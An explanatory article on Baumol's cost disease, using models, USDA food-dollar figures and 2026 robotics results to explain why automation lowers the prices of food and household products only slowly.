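# Why food and household products resist cost cuts from automation, and how far Baumol's cost disease explains it

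## How Baumol's cost disease works

Baumol's cost disease, also called the Baumol effect, is the rise in the relative price of work whose productivity grows slowly, because its wages must keep up with wages elsewhere. The Princeton economists William Baumol and William Bowen described it in the 1960s to explain why theatres and orchestras were always short of money. Baumol soon extended it to schools, hospitals and city budgets. It may also explain why meals, cuts of meat and parcel deliveries have not fallen in price as software has become far cheaper and more capable. The explanation requires only that other industries improve faster, not that there is waste or profiteering in the trades whose prices rise.

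### The string quartet

Baumol and Bowen (1966), in *Performing Arts*, studied the finances of American theatre, opera, music and dance, and traced their financial trouble to technology. Economy-wide output per man-hour had grown at roughly 2 per cent a year for half a century. A car factory that raised wages could cover some or all of the increase by making more cars per hour, but an orchestra could not, because the audience pays for the performers' labour itself. Each pay rise therefore added directly to the orchestra's costs. Their best-known illustration, which New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)* quotes, is a 45-minute Schubert quartet. Nobody had found a way for four players to perform it live with much less than three man-hours of effort.

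The players' pay cannot stay where it was in Schubert's day, though, because a violinist can give up music, retrain and work in a factory. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* makes this point alongside a calculation by the economists Eric Helland and Alex Tabarrok. A performance of Beethoven's String Quartet No. 14 takes 2.66 hours of labour, which was worth $3.02 at the average wage of 1826 ($1.14 an hour) and $70.33 at the 2010 wage ($26.44), or 23 times as much. The piece took no longer to play, but workers elsewhere had become more productive, so 2.66 hours of anyone's time could produce far more of other things.

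In a review of *Performing Arts*, the economist Peter Albin called the book's data fragmentary but thought its theoretical argument had enormous force even on its own. A paper devoted to that argument soon followed.

### The two-sector model

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, imagined an economy with two sectors. Output per hour of labour never changes in the first and grows at a constant compound rate r, say 2 per cent a year, in the second. Workers in both sectors earn the same hourly wage, which also grows at r. Baumol ignored every cost except labour, a simplification he called "patently unrealistic" but harmless to the argument.

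Write Y for output, L for hours of labour and t for time in years. Let a and b stand for output per hour in the two sectors at the start, and W for the starting wage. Then:

- Slow sector output: Y₁ = aL₁
- Fast sector output: Y₂ = bL₂e^(rt)
- Hourly wage in both sectors at time t: We^(rt)

The cost of one unit is the wage bill divided by output:

- Slow sector: C₁ = We^(rt)L₁ / aL₁ = We^(rt)/a
- Fast sector: C₂ = We^(rt)L₂ / bL₂e^(rt) = W/b

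Wages and productivity grow at the same rate in the fast sector, so unit cost stays at W/b. In the slow sector, no productivity growth offsets the rising wage, so unit cost rises at rate r without limit. The ratio of the slow sector's unit cost to the fast sector's is C₁/C₂ = (b/a)e^(rt). If prices follow costs, the relative price of the slow sector's output also rises at rate r.

The wage cancels out of that ratio, so Baumol's assumption that wages grow at exactly r affects only the general level of prices. If inflation pushed wages up at 5 per cent a year, both unit costs would rise faster, but their ratio would still grow at r. If the slow sector's productivity also grows, but at a lower rate s, the sector's relative price still rises, at r − s.

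Forty years later Baumol (2006), in *The Arts in the "New Economy"*, called part of this "mere tautology", since an activity whose productivity falls behind must need relatively more input than the others. He added that the disease is a by-product of growth. Before the industrial era productivity barely grew anywhere, so differences in its growth were too small to cause a noticeable cost disease.

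### A meal and a saucepan over thirty years

Suppose that a restaurant meal and a factory-made saucepan each take half an hour of labour, counting everyone involved, and that the wage is $20 an hour, so each costs $10. Over the next 30 years, output per hour in the saucepan factories and wages everywhere both rise by 2 per cent a year, while the kitchen gets no faster.

After thirty years of 2 per cent annual growth, the wage has risen by a factor of 1.81, to $36.23. A saucepan now takes about 17 minutes of labour, so it still costs $10. The meal still takes half an hour of labour, which now costs $18.11.

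Whether the meal has become more expensive depends on how its price is measured. Its money price, the figure on the menu, has risen by 81 per cent. Its relative price, measured against the prices of other goods, has risen by the same proportion, so a meal that used to cost as much as one saucepan now costs as much as 1.81 saucepans. Its price in working time, which is how long a person on the average wage must work to buy it, has not changed. The table adds two variations.

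| The meal | Year 0 | Year 30: kitchen no faster | Year 30: kitchen productivity up 0.5% a year | Year 30: kitchen no faster, wages up 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money price | $10.00 | $18.11 | $15.60 | $32.43 |
| Relative price, in saucepans | 1.00 | 1.81 | 1.56 | 1.81 |
| Price in working time | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 26 minutes | 30 minutes |

In the last column, extra inflation has more than tripled the money price but left the other two measures unchanged, so a rising menu price alone is poor evidence of cost disease. The second-to-last column is probably closer to most real trades, where productivity rises slowly. In that column, the meal's price measured in saucepans has risen 56 per cent, but the customer works four minutes less than before to earn it.

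So a good can become more expensive relative to other goods without becoming less affordable. Suppose a worker spends 20 hours' pay on meals and 20 on saucepans, which represent factory goods here. At the start, that buys 40 of each. After 30 years, if the kitchen has become no faster, it buys the same 40 meals but 72 saucepans. Baumol credited the general point to the Cambridge economist Joan Robinson, in a column that New York University posted as *In an op-ed, Prof. William Baumol discusses rising education and healthcare costs*. If productivity is rising in every industry, however unevenly, then everything takes less human labour than it used to, and labour is surely the real cost. In his 2006 essay, Baumol attributed the belief that society must cut back on slow-sector services to "a sort of money illusion".

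This reassurance applies to people whose pay keeps up with the average. If one worker's wage grew at 1 per cent a year while the average grew at 2, the time that worker needed to earn the same meal would rise from 30 minutes to 40. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* discusses this problem for personal services, whose prices may rise faster than poorer people's incomes as inequality grows.

### Productivity and labour cost in official statistics

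Baumol's model has one input, labour, so "productivity" can only mean output per hour. Real industries also use machines, fuel and materials, and statisticians use several measures of productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, defines labour productivity as the ratio of real output to hours worked. This ratio can rise because of better methods or management, or just because each worker has more equipment.

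Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of all measured inputs combined. For an individual industry the inputs are labour, capital, energy, materials and purchased services. TFP growth is whatever growth in output remains after subtracting the growth of those inputs, each weighted by its share of cost. For the economy as a whole the bureau links the two measures roughly like this:

growth of labour productivity ≈ growth of TFP + capital's share × growth of capital per hour + labour's share × growth of labour composition

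"Labour composition" is an adjustment for the skills and experience of the workforce. If capital's share is one third and capital per hour grows by 3 per cent, labour productivity grows by 1 per cent even with no change in TFP or the workforce. The difference between labour productivity and TFP matters for food plants and warehouses because a firm can replace workers with machines that cost nearly as much, which raises labour productivity but makes the product hardly any cheaper.

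Unit labour cost is the labour cost of one unit of output. A bakery that pays $30 an hour and bakes 60 loaves per hour of labour has a unit labour cost of 50 cents. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industry Productivity Measures* explains that unit labour cost rises when hourly compensation grows faster than labour productivity and falls when it grows more slowly. Its growth rate is roughly the difference between the two, so if pay grows by 4 per cent and productivity by 1 per cent, unit labour cost grows by about 3 per cent. Unit labour cost is the closest measure in the official data to C₁ and C₂, but it leaves out flour, electricity and rent, so the price of a loaf can fall even in a year when its unit labour cost rises.

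### The three conditions

The model describes actual prices only where three conditions hold, and the first is a gap in productivity growth. Baumol called this his one essential premise, and he made a stronger claim about it than the algebra requires. He held that productivity grows slowly in an activity because of its technological structure, regardless of its history. People who buy an air conditioner don't know or care how many hours of labour went into it, so manufacturers can keep reducing the labour. In a school, the labour is itself the product, and people judge quality partly by the number of pupils per teacher.

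That reasoning fits a string quartet and perhaps a waiter, but not obviously a packet of chicken thighs, whose buyer cares no more about the labour that went into it than the buyer of an air conditioner does. Where productivity in butchering or delivery grows slowly, the cause must be something other than the customer's wish for human effort.

The second condition is that wages move together across sectors, though they need not be equal. Baumol argued that workers have some mobility in the long run, so pay in one trade can lag behind pay in another for a while but not indefinitely, unless the lagging trade is disappearing. If employers in the slow sector could hold wages flat whatever other sectors paid, their costs would stay flat too, but he thought this very unlikely.

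The third condition is that buyers do not move away from the slow sector's good as it becomes relatively more expensive. Its unit cost rises whatever they do, but it strains their budgets only if they keep buying it. If people always divide their spending between meals and saucepans in the same proportion, the number of meals per saucepan in the 30-year example falls to 55 per cent of its starting level and keeps falling towards zero. Baumol believed that fine hand-worked furniture and made-to-measure clothes had already shrunk to a luxury trade in this way, and that restaurants serving true haute cuisine might follow. He expected some of the work to pass to amateurs, and he counted cooking among their activities.

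Suppose instead that people insist on one meal for every saucepan. Workers must then move into the slow sector. If half the workforce starts in kitchens, 64 per cent works there after 30 years, and growth in total output slows from about 1 per cent a year to 0.7 per cent. This result gave rise to the view that the cost disease holds back whole economies. Coey (2025) uses an example with houses and computer code to show that the slowdown need not cause much hardship. Builders never get faster, but as code needs fewer people, the rest take up building, and the economy ends up with nearly twice as many houses as it began with. Similarly, the 64 per cent in kitchens produce 29 per cent more meals than the original half did.

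These cases differ in their elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one good or input can replace another. When the elasticity is one, spending shares stay constant, as in the furniture story. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, explains that when it is below one, the fall in the fast sector's prices outweighs the growth in its output, so its share of spending shrinks while the slow sector's grows. When it is above one, spending shifts towards the good that is getting cheaper, and the slow good's share shrinks towards zero.

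The elasticity can also change. Coey argues that as a good with slow productivity growth becomes more expensive, inventors stand to gain more from creating a substitute. He notes the irony that Baumol's standard example, the string quartet, now has rather good substitutes. Most people who listen to string quartets now listen to recordings.

### Fast and slow by degree

Baumol acknowledged in the 1967 paper that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance. He described the difference between his two sectors as "a matter of degree rather than an absolute dichotomy", with many kinds of activity in between. *Baumol's common cold* quotes his 2012 book, where he grants that even live music has benefited from considerable savings in time since Mozart's day.

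Baumol's original examples of activities with slow productivity growth included restaurants and retailing. He acknowledged that self-service, supermarkets and prewrapping had each raised retail output per worker, but he did not expect such gains to keep accumulating as they did in manufacturing, his clearest example of fast productivity growth. Most food and household products depend on both kinds of activity. A supermarket roast chicken, for example, has to be farmed, slaughtered, transported, cooked and sold by a shop assistant, and there is no reason for productivity to grow at the same rate at every stage.

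## How the slowest steps come to dominate the cost of a product

When productivity grows quickly in some of the steps that go into a product and slowly in others, the product usually gets cheaper at first. But the slow steps make up a growing share of its cost, so the price falls by a smaller percentage each year and may eventually rise. A slow step here means one whose productivity grows more slowly than the economy's average, however quickly the people doing it work.

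### Asymptotic stagnancy

Each sector in Baumol's 1967 model had either fast or slow productivity growth, never a mixture of the two. *Unbalanced Growth Revisited* (Baumol, Blackman and Wolff, 1985) added a third kind of activity, called "asymptotically stagnant". It combines a "progressive" input, whose productivity grows quickly, with a "stagnant" one, whose productivity barely grows, in roughly fixed proportions. As the progressive input gets cheaper, the stagnant one ends up taking nearly all of the budget. The activity's costs then behave much like those of a wholly stagnant activity, such as a string quartet performance.

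Television was one of Baumol's examples. An hour of new drama needs actors, rehearsals, a crew and an hour of transmission. Electronics made transmission much cheaper, but acting a scene for a camera takes about as long as acting it on a stage. Extra transmission can't replace actors, so once transmission costs next to nothing, an hour of television costs about as much as the performance. Baumol pointed out that cinema tickets and prime-time television had been rising in price at least as fast as tickets to the commercial theatre.

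Computing is a more surprising case. Baumol's *Information Technology and the Service Sector* cites estimates from the 1985 paper that handwork, such as writing software and maintaining the machines, rose from perhaps 20 per cent of computing budgets at the start of the 1970s to some 80 per cent at the end. For prices alone to explain that shift, with the mix of hardware and handwork unchanged, hardware would have had to become 16 times cheaper relative to handwork, a fall of about 24 per cent a year. This is a rough inference, because budgets also depend on how much software firms buy. Baumol expected computing to develop the same cost structure as violin playing and private tuition, and its relative price to rise as a result.

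Software no longer looks like a handicraft. The Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.5 did better than any human on the company's two-hour coding exam. Baumol's reasoning about mixed products holds for as long as the slow step stays slow, whichever step that is. But it gives no way to predict how long that will be, and he seems to have guessed wrong about computing.

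### A dollar of machine work and handwork

Suppose a product costs a dollar to make, with 80 cents spent on a machine-made input and 20 cents on handwork. We measure costs relative to the average wage to remove the effect of general wage growth, so a cent always represents the same amount of working time. Measured this way, the machine-made input gets 5 per cent cheaper every year, while the handwork stays at 20 cents because it takes as long as before. After t years the product costs 80 × 0.95^t + 20 cents.

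| Year | Machine-made input | Handwork | Total | Handwork's share of cost | Yearly fall in the total | Money cost if wages grow 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0¢ | 20¢ | 100.0¢ | 20% | 4.0% | $1.00 |
| 10 | 47.9¢ | 20¢ | 67.9¢ | 29% | 3.5% | $0.83 |
| 20 | 28.7¢ | 20¢ | 48.7¢ | 41% | 2.9% | $0.72 |
| 30 | 17.2¢ | 20¢ | 37.2¢ | 54% | 2.3% | $0.67 |
| 50 | 6.2¢ | 20¢ | 26.2¢ | 76% | 1.2% | $0.70 |
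| 100 | 0.5¢ | 20¢ | 20.5¢ | 98% | 0.1% | $1.48 |

The machine-made input gets cheaper at the same rate throughout. At the start it accounts for 80 per cent of the cost, so making it 5 per cent cheaper takes 4 per cent off the total. After 30 years it accounts for only 46 per cent, and another 5 per cent cut in its cost takes about 2.3 per cent off the total. The total can't fall below 20 cents, however long this continues.

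Measured in money, the cost eventually stops falling and starts to rise. If wages grow by 2 per cent a year, it reaches a low of about 67 cents around year 36 and is back to a dollar around year 78. By then the buyer needs only about a fifth of the original working time to pay for the product. Someone who watched only the first 20 years would see the cost in money drop by more than a quarter, and would probably conclude that the cost disease did not affect the product.

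The handwork also affects the total more than you would expect from its original 20 per cent share. If the machine-made input got 6 per cent cheaper each year instead of 5, the total after 30 years would be 32.5 cents instead of 37.2. If the machine-made input stayed at 5 per cent and the handwork got just 1 per cent cheaper each year, the total would be 32 cents. After 50 years, the total would be about 24 cents in the first case and 18 in the second.

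### Weak links

Fixed proportions suit an hour of television better than they suit most products. A restaurant that is short of cooks can buy vegetables ready chopped, and a factory can redesign a part so that it needs less assembly. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a formula that allows for some substitution of this kind. They treat output as the result of many tasks, all of them necessary:

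Y = (Y₁^ρ + Y₂^ρ + … + Yₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is total output, Y₁ to Yₙ are the amounts of each task, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The full model also gives each task a weight and multiplies the result by a general productivity term. Jones and Tonetti assume σ is 0.3, which makes ρ about −2.3.

Suppose a kitchen has two tasks, taking orders and cooking, and starts with one unit of each. Each task then contributes 1 to the sum inside the brackets. If software lets the kitchen take ten times as many orders, the order-taking term shrinks from 1 to about 0.005, because ρ is negative. That term approaches zero as order-taking grows without limit, but the cooking term stays at 1, so the sum can't fall below 1. Total output is the sum raised to a negative power, so it can't rise above 1, the amount of cooking.

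Doubling the kitchen's capacity to take orders raises its output by 25 per cent from the starting level. Multiplying the original capacity by ten raises output by 34 per cent from that level, which is nearly all of the 35 per cent gain that unlimited capacity would bring.

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks were zero, the tasks would have to be done in fixed proportions, and extra order-taking would add nothing. With an elasticity of one or more, a single cook could produce unlimited dinners given unlimited order-taking. No real cook could do that, which is a good reason to think the elasticity in a real kitchen is below one, though it doesn't show how far below.

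Jones calls an essential task that limits total output a weak link. In his talk, he mentions the single failed seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger and the supply-chain problems of the Covid-19 pandemic. He adds that weak links earn high returns because they are the source of scarcity. This is consistent with Baumol's result, in which the task that holds back output also takes a growing share of the money.

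The evidence for 0.3 is indirect, because economists have mostly estimated how easily capital can replace labour rather than how easily one task can replace another. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many such studies that found an average of 0.3, along with recent papers that found values between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that σ must be lower than these figures, because firms replace workers partly by moving whole tasks to machines, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. Applying 0.3 to a restaurant or a meat plant is still a guess.

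They also point to spending on computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. The share of US private business income that goes to computers and other information technology rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s, but has since fallen to about 3 per cent. The falling share fits an elasticity below one, although other things may have contributed.

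### Infinite software

Jones and Tonetti use the formula to ask what would happen if some group of tasks became infinitely productive overnight while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy's costs, total output is multiplied by:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When s is small, the gain is roughly σ/(1 − σ) times s. Software makes up about 2 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP), and Jones concluded in his talk that with infinite software "we'd be just 2% richer".

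That figure assumes an elasticity of one half, at which the gain equals the share. With the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use elsewhere in their paper, the gain is only about 0.9 per cent, and with an elasticity of three quarters it is about 6 per cent. When the share is small, the gain stays small unless the elasticity is close to one.

The elasticity matters much more when a large share of the economy is automated. Jones and Tonetti also consider making all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer, infinitely productive. They assume that this work accounts for a third of GDP. Output would rise by a little under a fifth if the elasticity is 0.3, rise by half if it is 0.5, and more than triple if it is 0.75. The estimates of the elasticity don't really justify confidence about the effect of automating a third of the economy.

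The 2 per cent result measures only the gain from better versions of the work that software already does. If software takes over work that people do now, the relevant share is what those people are paid, which may be far more than 2 per cent. The calculation also leaves out any effect software has on other tasks, such as helping to invent a better oven. In the paper's longer simulations, automation spreads to new tasks and growth gradually speeds up. Applying the idea to food therefore requires knowing how much of its price pays for people's work.

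### The food dollar

The US Department of Agriculture publishes a breakdown of this kind. Its food dollar stands for a dollar that American consumers spend on food produced in the United States, both in shops and in restaurants. For 2024, as the USDA Economic Research Service's *Food Dollar* (2026) reports, that spending came to $2.17 trillion. The service divides the dollar in three separate ways, which it calls bills:

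- The marketing bill separates what farms receive for their crops and animals from everything that happens afterwards.
- The industry group bill divides the dollar among industries, such as farming, food processing, transport and restaurants.
- The primary factor bill divides it among employees' pay and benefits, income from property, taxes and imported inputs.

Each bill covers the whole dollar, so adding a figure from one to a figure from another counts some of the money twice.

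Pay and benefits accounted for 54.1 cents of the food dollar in 2024, or $1.17 trillion. Property income, which includes profits and the return on buildings and machines, accounted for 32.7 cents, taxes for 7.2 cents, and imported inputs for the remaining 6 cents or so. The 54.1 cents covers the whole domestic supply chain, including the wages of people who never touch food, such as a trucking firm's bookkeeper. It probably still understates the importance of human work, because the income of a farmer or café owner who takes profits instead of a salary counts as property income.

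Labour makes up more of the cost of restaurant meals than of groceries. Pay and benefits accounted for 47.1 cents of each dollar spent on groceries (officially "food at home") and 59.1 cents of each dollar spent at restaurants and other places that serve meals ("food away from home"). The food services industry, which is mainly restaurants, added 38.6 cents of value to the average food dollar, even though that average includes spending on groceries. Its share rose by 1.1 cents in a year as people spent more on eating out. Part of the rise in labour's share of the food dollar, from 52.0 cents in 2023 to 54.1 in 2024, therefore comes from a change in what people bought, so the rise is weak evidence that any particular meal needed more work.

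Farms received 11.8 cents of the food dollar for the crops and animals that went into food, not counting sales to other farms. This is called the farm share. Farms spent 5.1 cents of it on fuel, fertiliser, machinery repairs and other inputs from businesses outside farming. The remaining 6.7 cents is farm value added, which pays for the work, land and equipment on the farms, as well as taxes and imported inputs.

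The right figure depends on the question. If the price of everything farms sell fell by half and all other costs stayed the same, food would become about 5.9 per cent cheaper, half of the 11.8 cents. To compare the work done on farms with the work done in restaurants, the right figures are 6.7 cents for farms and 38.6 cents for food services, since both exclude what each industry buys from others. For restaurant meals alone, the farm share is only 7.1 cents, so a meal would be about 7 per cent cheaper if the restaurant's suppliers paid nothing for crops and livestock.

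These figures come from a new method and aren't comparable with earlier editions of the food dollar. *A More Detailed Food Dollar* (Baker and Zachary, 2026) describes how the service rebuilt its model in March 2026 and revised its estimates back to 2007. Food now includes bottled water, soft drinks, coffee and tea, which use few farm products for their price. That change alone lowered the 2024 farm share from 12.3 to 11.8 cents.

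The new model also tracks food through places that the old one handled poorly, such as stadiums, hospitals and schools. The national accounts include part of the cost of a ballpark hot dog in the cost of putting on the game, and they treat business meals, worth more than $200 billion in 2017, as a cost of the business that paid for them. By separating the food from these activities, Baker and Zachary assign more farm produce to meals away from home and less to groceries than the old model did. They also narrowed the wholesale category to the sale of food itself, which cut its share by about 5 cents. That drop came from the service moving some of the wholesalers' work into other categories, so it isn't evidence that wholesalers became more efficient.

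### What cheaper software could take off the price of food

Paid work accounts for 54.1 cents of the average food dollar. If software could do a fifth of that work, which now costs 10.8 cents, for half as much, it would save 5.4 cents. If producers passed the whole saving on to customers and no other cost changed, food would be about 5.4 per cent cheaper. Groceries would be 4.7 per cent cheaper, and meals away from home 5.9 per cent.

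Neither assumption is a forecast, so it is worth varying both:

| Share of paid work that software does | Software costs half as much as people | Software costs a tenth as much | Software is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7% cheaper | 4.9% cheaper | 5.4% cheaper |
| 20% | 5.4% cheaper | 9.7% cheaper | 10.8% cheaper |
| 40% | 10.8% cheaper | 19.5% cheaper | 21.6% cheaper |

Once software does a task for a tenth of the old cost, little is left to save on that task. In the middle row, cutting the cost from a tenth to nothing lowers the price of food by only about another 1 per cent. Doubling the amount of work that software can do always doubles the saving. So as software gets cheaper, the range of jobs it can take over soon matters more than further cuts in its cost.

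Restaurants show how hard it may be to extend that range. A dollar spent on food away from home includes 59.1 cents of pay. Food service workers, most of whom cook, carry, serve or clean, receive 44.2 cents of it. Everyone else in the supply chain, from farm workers and meat packers to drivers and accountants, shares the other 14.9 cents. Even if software halved the cost of all this other labour, the meal would be only about 7.5 per cent cheaper.

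This arithmetic may be too pessimistic, because software can make physical work faster without doing any of it. A route planner may let a driver deliver more parcels in an hour, and better forecasts of demand may leave cooks with less idle time. Baumol wrote that information technology had raised productivity in food catering and retailing. If software made everyone in the food supply chain 10 per cent more productive for the same hourly pay, labour costs would fall by about 9 per cent and food would become roughly 4.9 per cent cheaper, before paying for the software.

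How often this happens depends on the trade. Baumol put rubbish collection at the other extreme, along with live theatre and the teaching of the humanities. Computers had helped such services with record keeping and word processing, but these don't get bins emptied any faster, and he thought the effects were "largely peripheral" and the savings had been negligible.

The calculation may also overstate the fall in prices, since it assumes that competition forces producers to pass on all their savings to customers. If they kept half of the saving as profit, food would become only 2.7 per cent cheaper. Some workers whose tasks are automated might also stay on the payroll. A small café that no longer needs anyone to take orders by phone may still need the same person at the counter, so the software becomes an additional cost.

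### A lower price and a falling price

A 5.4 per cent saving on all domestically produced food would be worth about $117 billion a year at 2024 levels of spending. Food would stay 5.4 per cent cheaper than it would otherwise have been, but this one-time drop would not change how fast prices rise or fall afterwards.

If the relative price of food would otherwise rise by 1 per cent a year and all the savings arrived at once, the relative price would return to its starting level in less than six years. If firms instead took ten years to adopt the software, the relative price would rise by a little under half a per cent a year during that decade, and then by 1 per cent a year again. Someone looking at prices halfway through might reasonably think that the cost disease was fading, even though the underlying trend had not changed.

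Software can keep getting cheaper after firms adopt it. In the original example, once the cost of the automated work has halved, it accounts for 5.4 cents of a meal or basket of groceries that now costs 94.6 cents. If software then gets 20 per cent cheaper every year, the price of food falls by 1.1 per cent in the first year. Ten years later, the yearly fall is only about 0.1 per cent, because the automated work by then costs less than a cent. The product made of machine work and handwork shows the same slowdown, but it happens faster here because the automated part is smaller to begin with.

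Cheaper software may also push up the cost of the remaining work, because restaurants and food plants would have to match any wage rises it caused in other industries. In the food example, people still do work that costs 43.3 cents. If the average wage grew one percentage point a year faster than before, that would add nearly half a per cent a year to the cost of food and cancel out the original saving in about 12 years. Customers on the average wage would still be better off.

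For the price of food to keep falling, automation has to keep reaching new tasks. Jones and Tonetti find the same pattern in the past growth of the US economy. In their model, a firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so the replacement saves nothing at first. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker did. But each improvement matters less as the task's share of cost shrinks, so growth would fade if machines did not take over further tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that private business would have lost at least 87 per cent of its growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 if machines had kept improving but taken on no new tasks.

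The reasoning seems safer to rely on than the 87 per cent figure, which depends heavily on uncertain inputs. No official statistics record what share of tasks machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool estimate it decade by decade, which they call a "heroic measurement". They calculate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people across private business. If automation spread half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum drops to 0.1 points. With an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the lost growth is at least 57 per cent.

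The same reasoning shows how much new automation food would need to keep getting cheaper. Suppose that software halves the cost of any work it takes over. To take one cent off the original food dollar every year, it would have to take over about 3.7 per cent of the original paid work each year. After 27 years it would have taken over all the paid work, and food would cost 27 per cent less than at the start. Well before then, software would already be handling all the orders, schedules and invoices, and most of the remaining work would be cutting, lifting, cooking and cleaning.

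## Why physical work is hard and costly to automate

People still do most of the cutting, lifting, cooking and cleaning behind a meal or a household product, because machines either can't do the work reliably or cost more than the workers they would replace. Better AI mostly helps with reliability. Whether a machine is cheaper than a worker also depends on wages, the price of motors and grippers, and how many hours a day there is work for the machine.

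### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make a computer play draughts or pass an intelligence test like an adult, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. A common explanation is that seeing, walking and grasping took millions of years to evolve and now happen without conscious thought, while mathematics is recent and takes effort. A chess problem therefore seems harder than picking up a ripe tomato, and people can't describe what their fingers do in enough detail for a programmer to copy it.

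The paradox may not last, because it is an observation about what engineers have found difficult so far. It also fits handling objects much better than moving around. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of the evidence on robots for the research group Epoch AI, found that robots that only had to move around were already working commercially, whereas most of those that had to handle objects were still in the lab. A robot can cross a room ten centimetres off course without doing any harm, but the same error would make it miss a glass it was reaching for or knock it over.

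### What makes handling difficult

A welding robot in a car factory can repeat one programmed movement thousands of times because every car body arrives in the same place with the same shape. Chicken thighs are harder to handle because they differ in size, slide about and change shape when squeezed. Cloth is difficult too. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) explains that a robot must grip a soft, slippery piece of fabric firmly enough to pick it up without distorting it.

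People solve this problem by touch, tightening their grip when they feel an object start to slip. Most robots rely on cameras, and the robot's own hand often blocks the view at the moment of contact. Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, calls this the problem of the "last few millimetres", according to the Caijing article *机器人开始“上班”了，但“顶班”还差最后几毫米* (古月, 2026). Robot hands also wear out. The most dexterous ones, which have touch sensors, last between a few weeks and three months in continuous industrial use. A manager at one robot company said a much cheaper hand broke after lifting five kilograms about 50 times.

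Small error rates add up over a working day. A robot that performs each action correctly 99 per cent of the time completes ten actions in a row without error only about 90 per cent of the time. At a packing station that handles 5,000 items a shift, failing on one item in a hundred would mean 50 failures, or about one every ten minutes. If a person needs two minutes to sort out each failure, fixing them would take more than an hour and a half of that person's shift.

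Raising an automated task's success rate by the last few percentage points can be slow. 古月 reports that the electronics and car maker Xiaomi took three months to raise the rate at one nut-fitting station from 90.2 to 98 per cent. Higher rates are possible where the parts are standard. The Chinese robot maker AgiBot reported 99.99 per cent on an electronics production line, according to 董静 in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年*.

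Equipment that handles food also has to be kept clean. Raw meat and sauces leave residue in joints and on grippers, so staff have to wash and disinfect the equipment, often every day. Smooth, sealed metal withstands this washing better than the soft fingertips and exposed sensors that would help with grip. If washing takes an hour of an eight-hour shift, the owner pays for a machine that is idle for an eighth of the shift.

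Robots also have far less data to learn from than language models, which learned from text already on the internet. Nobody has a comparable record of how hard people press when they peel a carrot. Yao Maoqing, a partner at AgiBot, estimates that robot developers have less than a ten-thousandth as much training data as developers of leading language models. According to 董静, Yao thinks robots may need about 100 million hours of data before they can follow open-ended instructions without extra training. Even then, he expects a basic success rate of only 70 to 80 per cent on common tasks. Collecting data with real robots is slow, and a mistake can break a part or the whole machine.

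Some developers are trying to get around the shortage by recording people instead. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, gathers about 35 minutes of human experience every second, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. At that rate it would take about five and a half years to collect 100 million hours, though an hour of human recordings may be less useful for training a robot than an hour of robot data.

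### What robots could do in late 2026

Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that about five million industrial robots were operating in 2025. Most follow a fixed routine. Robots that can adapt to new objects and instructions are much newer, and their success rates mean little without a description of the task.

*On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusual test at Apple in which a general AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, directly controlled a robot arm using three cameras, with no demonstrations or training for the tasks. The arm attempted 12 tabletop tasks, such as nesting cups or putting every tool except the hammer in a bin, nine times each. The team ran the same tasks with two leading models built for robots, FLUX 3 Action and π0.5.

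Figure tested its humanoid robot in 30 homes it had never entered. The robot had to put away 13 to 15 toys, fold towels or make a bed. According to 腾讯科技, the company gave no credit for partly finished work and counted any safety intervention by a person as a failure. But the robot had already practised the same three chores elsewhere. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a video in which it folded four towels almost without a mistake.

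The table adds a much narrower job, a 24-hour run in which a robot from Dyna Robotics folded more than 850 napkins.

| System and task | Complete successes | Speed | Preparation and human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 driving an arm, 12 tabletop tasks (Bagherieh and colleagues) | 96% | 280 seconds per success, including 211 of reasoning | No training for the tasks |
| FLUX 3 Action, same tasks | 45% | 44 seconds per success | Robot-specific training |
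| π0.5, same tasks | 28% | 62 seconds per success | Robot-specific training |
| Figure's humanoid, three chores in unfamiliar homes (Salvador) | 56% | Over five minutes to fold four towels (智东西) | Practice on the same chores elsewhere |
| Dyna's robot, folding napkins (Rivière and Denain) | 99.4% | About 60% of human speed | No human help during the run |

The napkin robot is reliable because it does one thing to one kind of object. Apple's system handles far more variety, but its arm spends three quarters of its time waiting for the model's next instruction, and Bagherieh and colleagues call the method "not yet practical". The comparison with the other two models also slightly favours Apple's system, because its software could recover and continue after a collision stopped the arm, whereas the same kind of stop ended a trial for the others. The other two models' average times cover only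 the trials they completed, which were mostly on the easier tasks.

Many published results for robots rest on very few trials. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that typical evaluations involve fewer than 15. A robot that fails one time in ten would still complete 14 trials without a failure about 23 per cent of the time, so a perfect score in a short test is weak evidence that a robot could work reliably for a whole shift.

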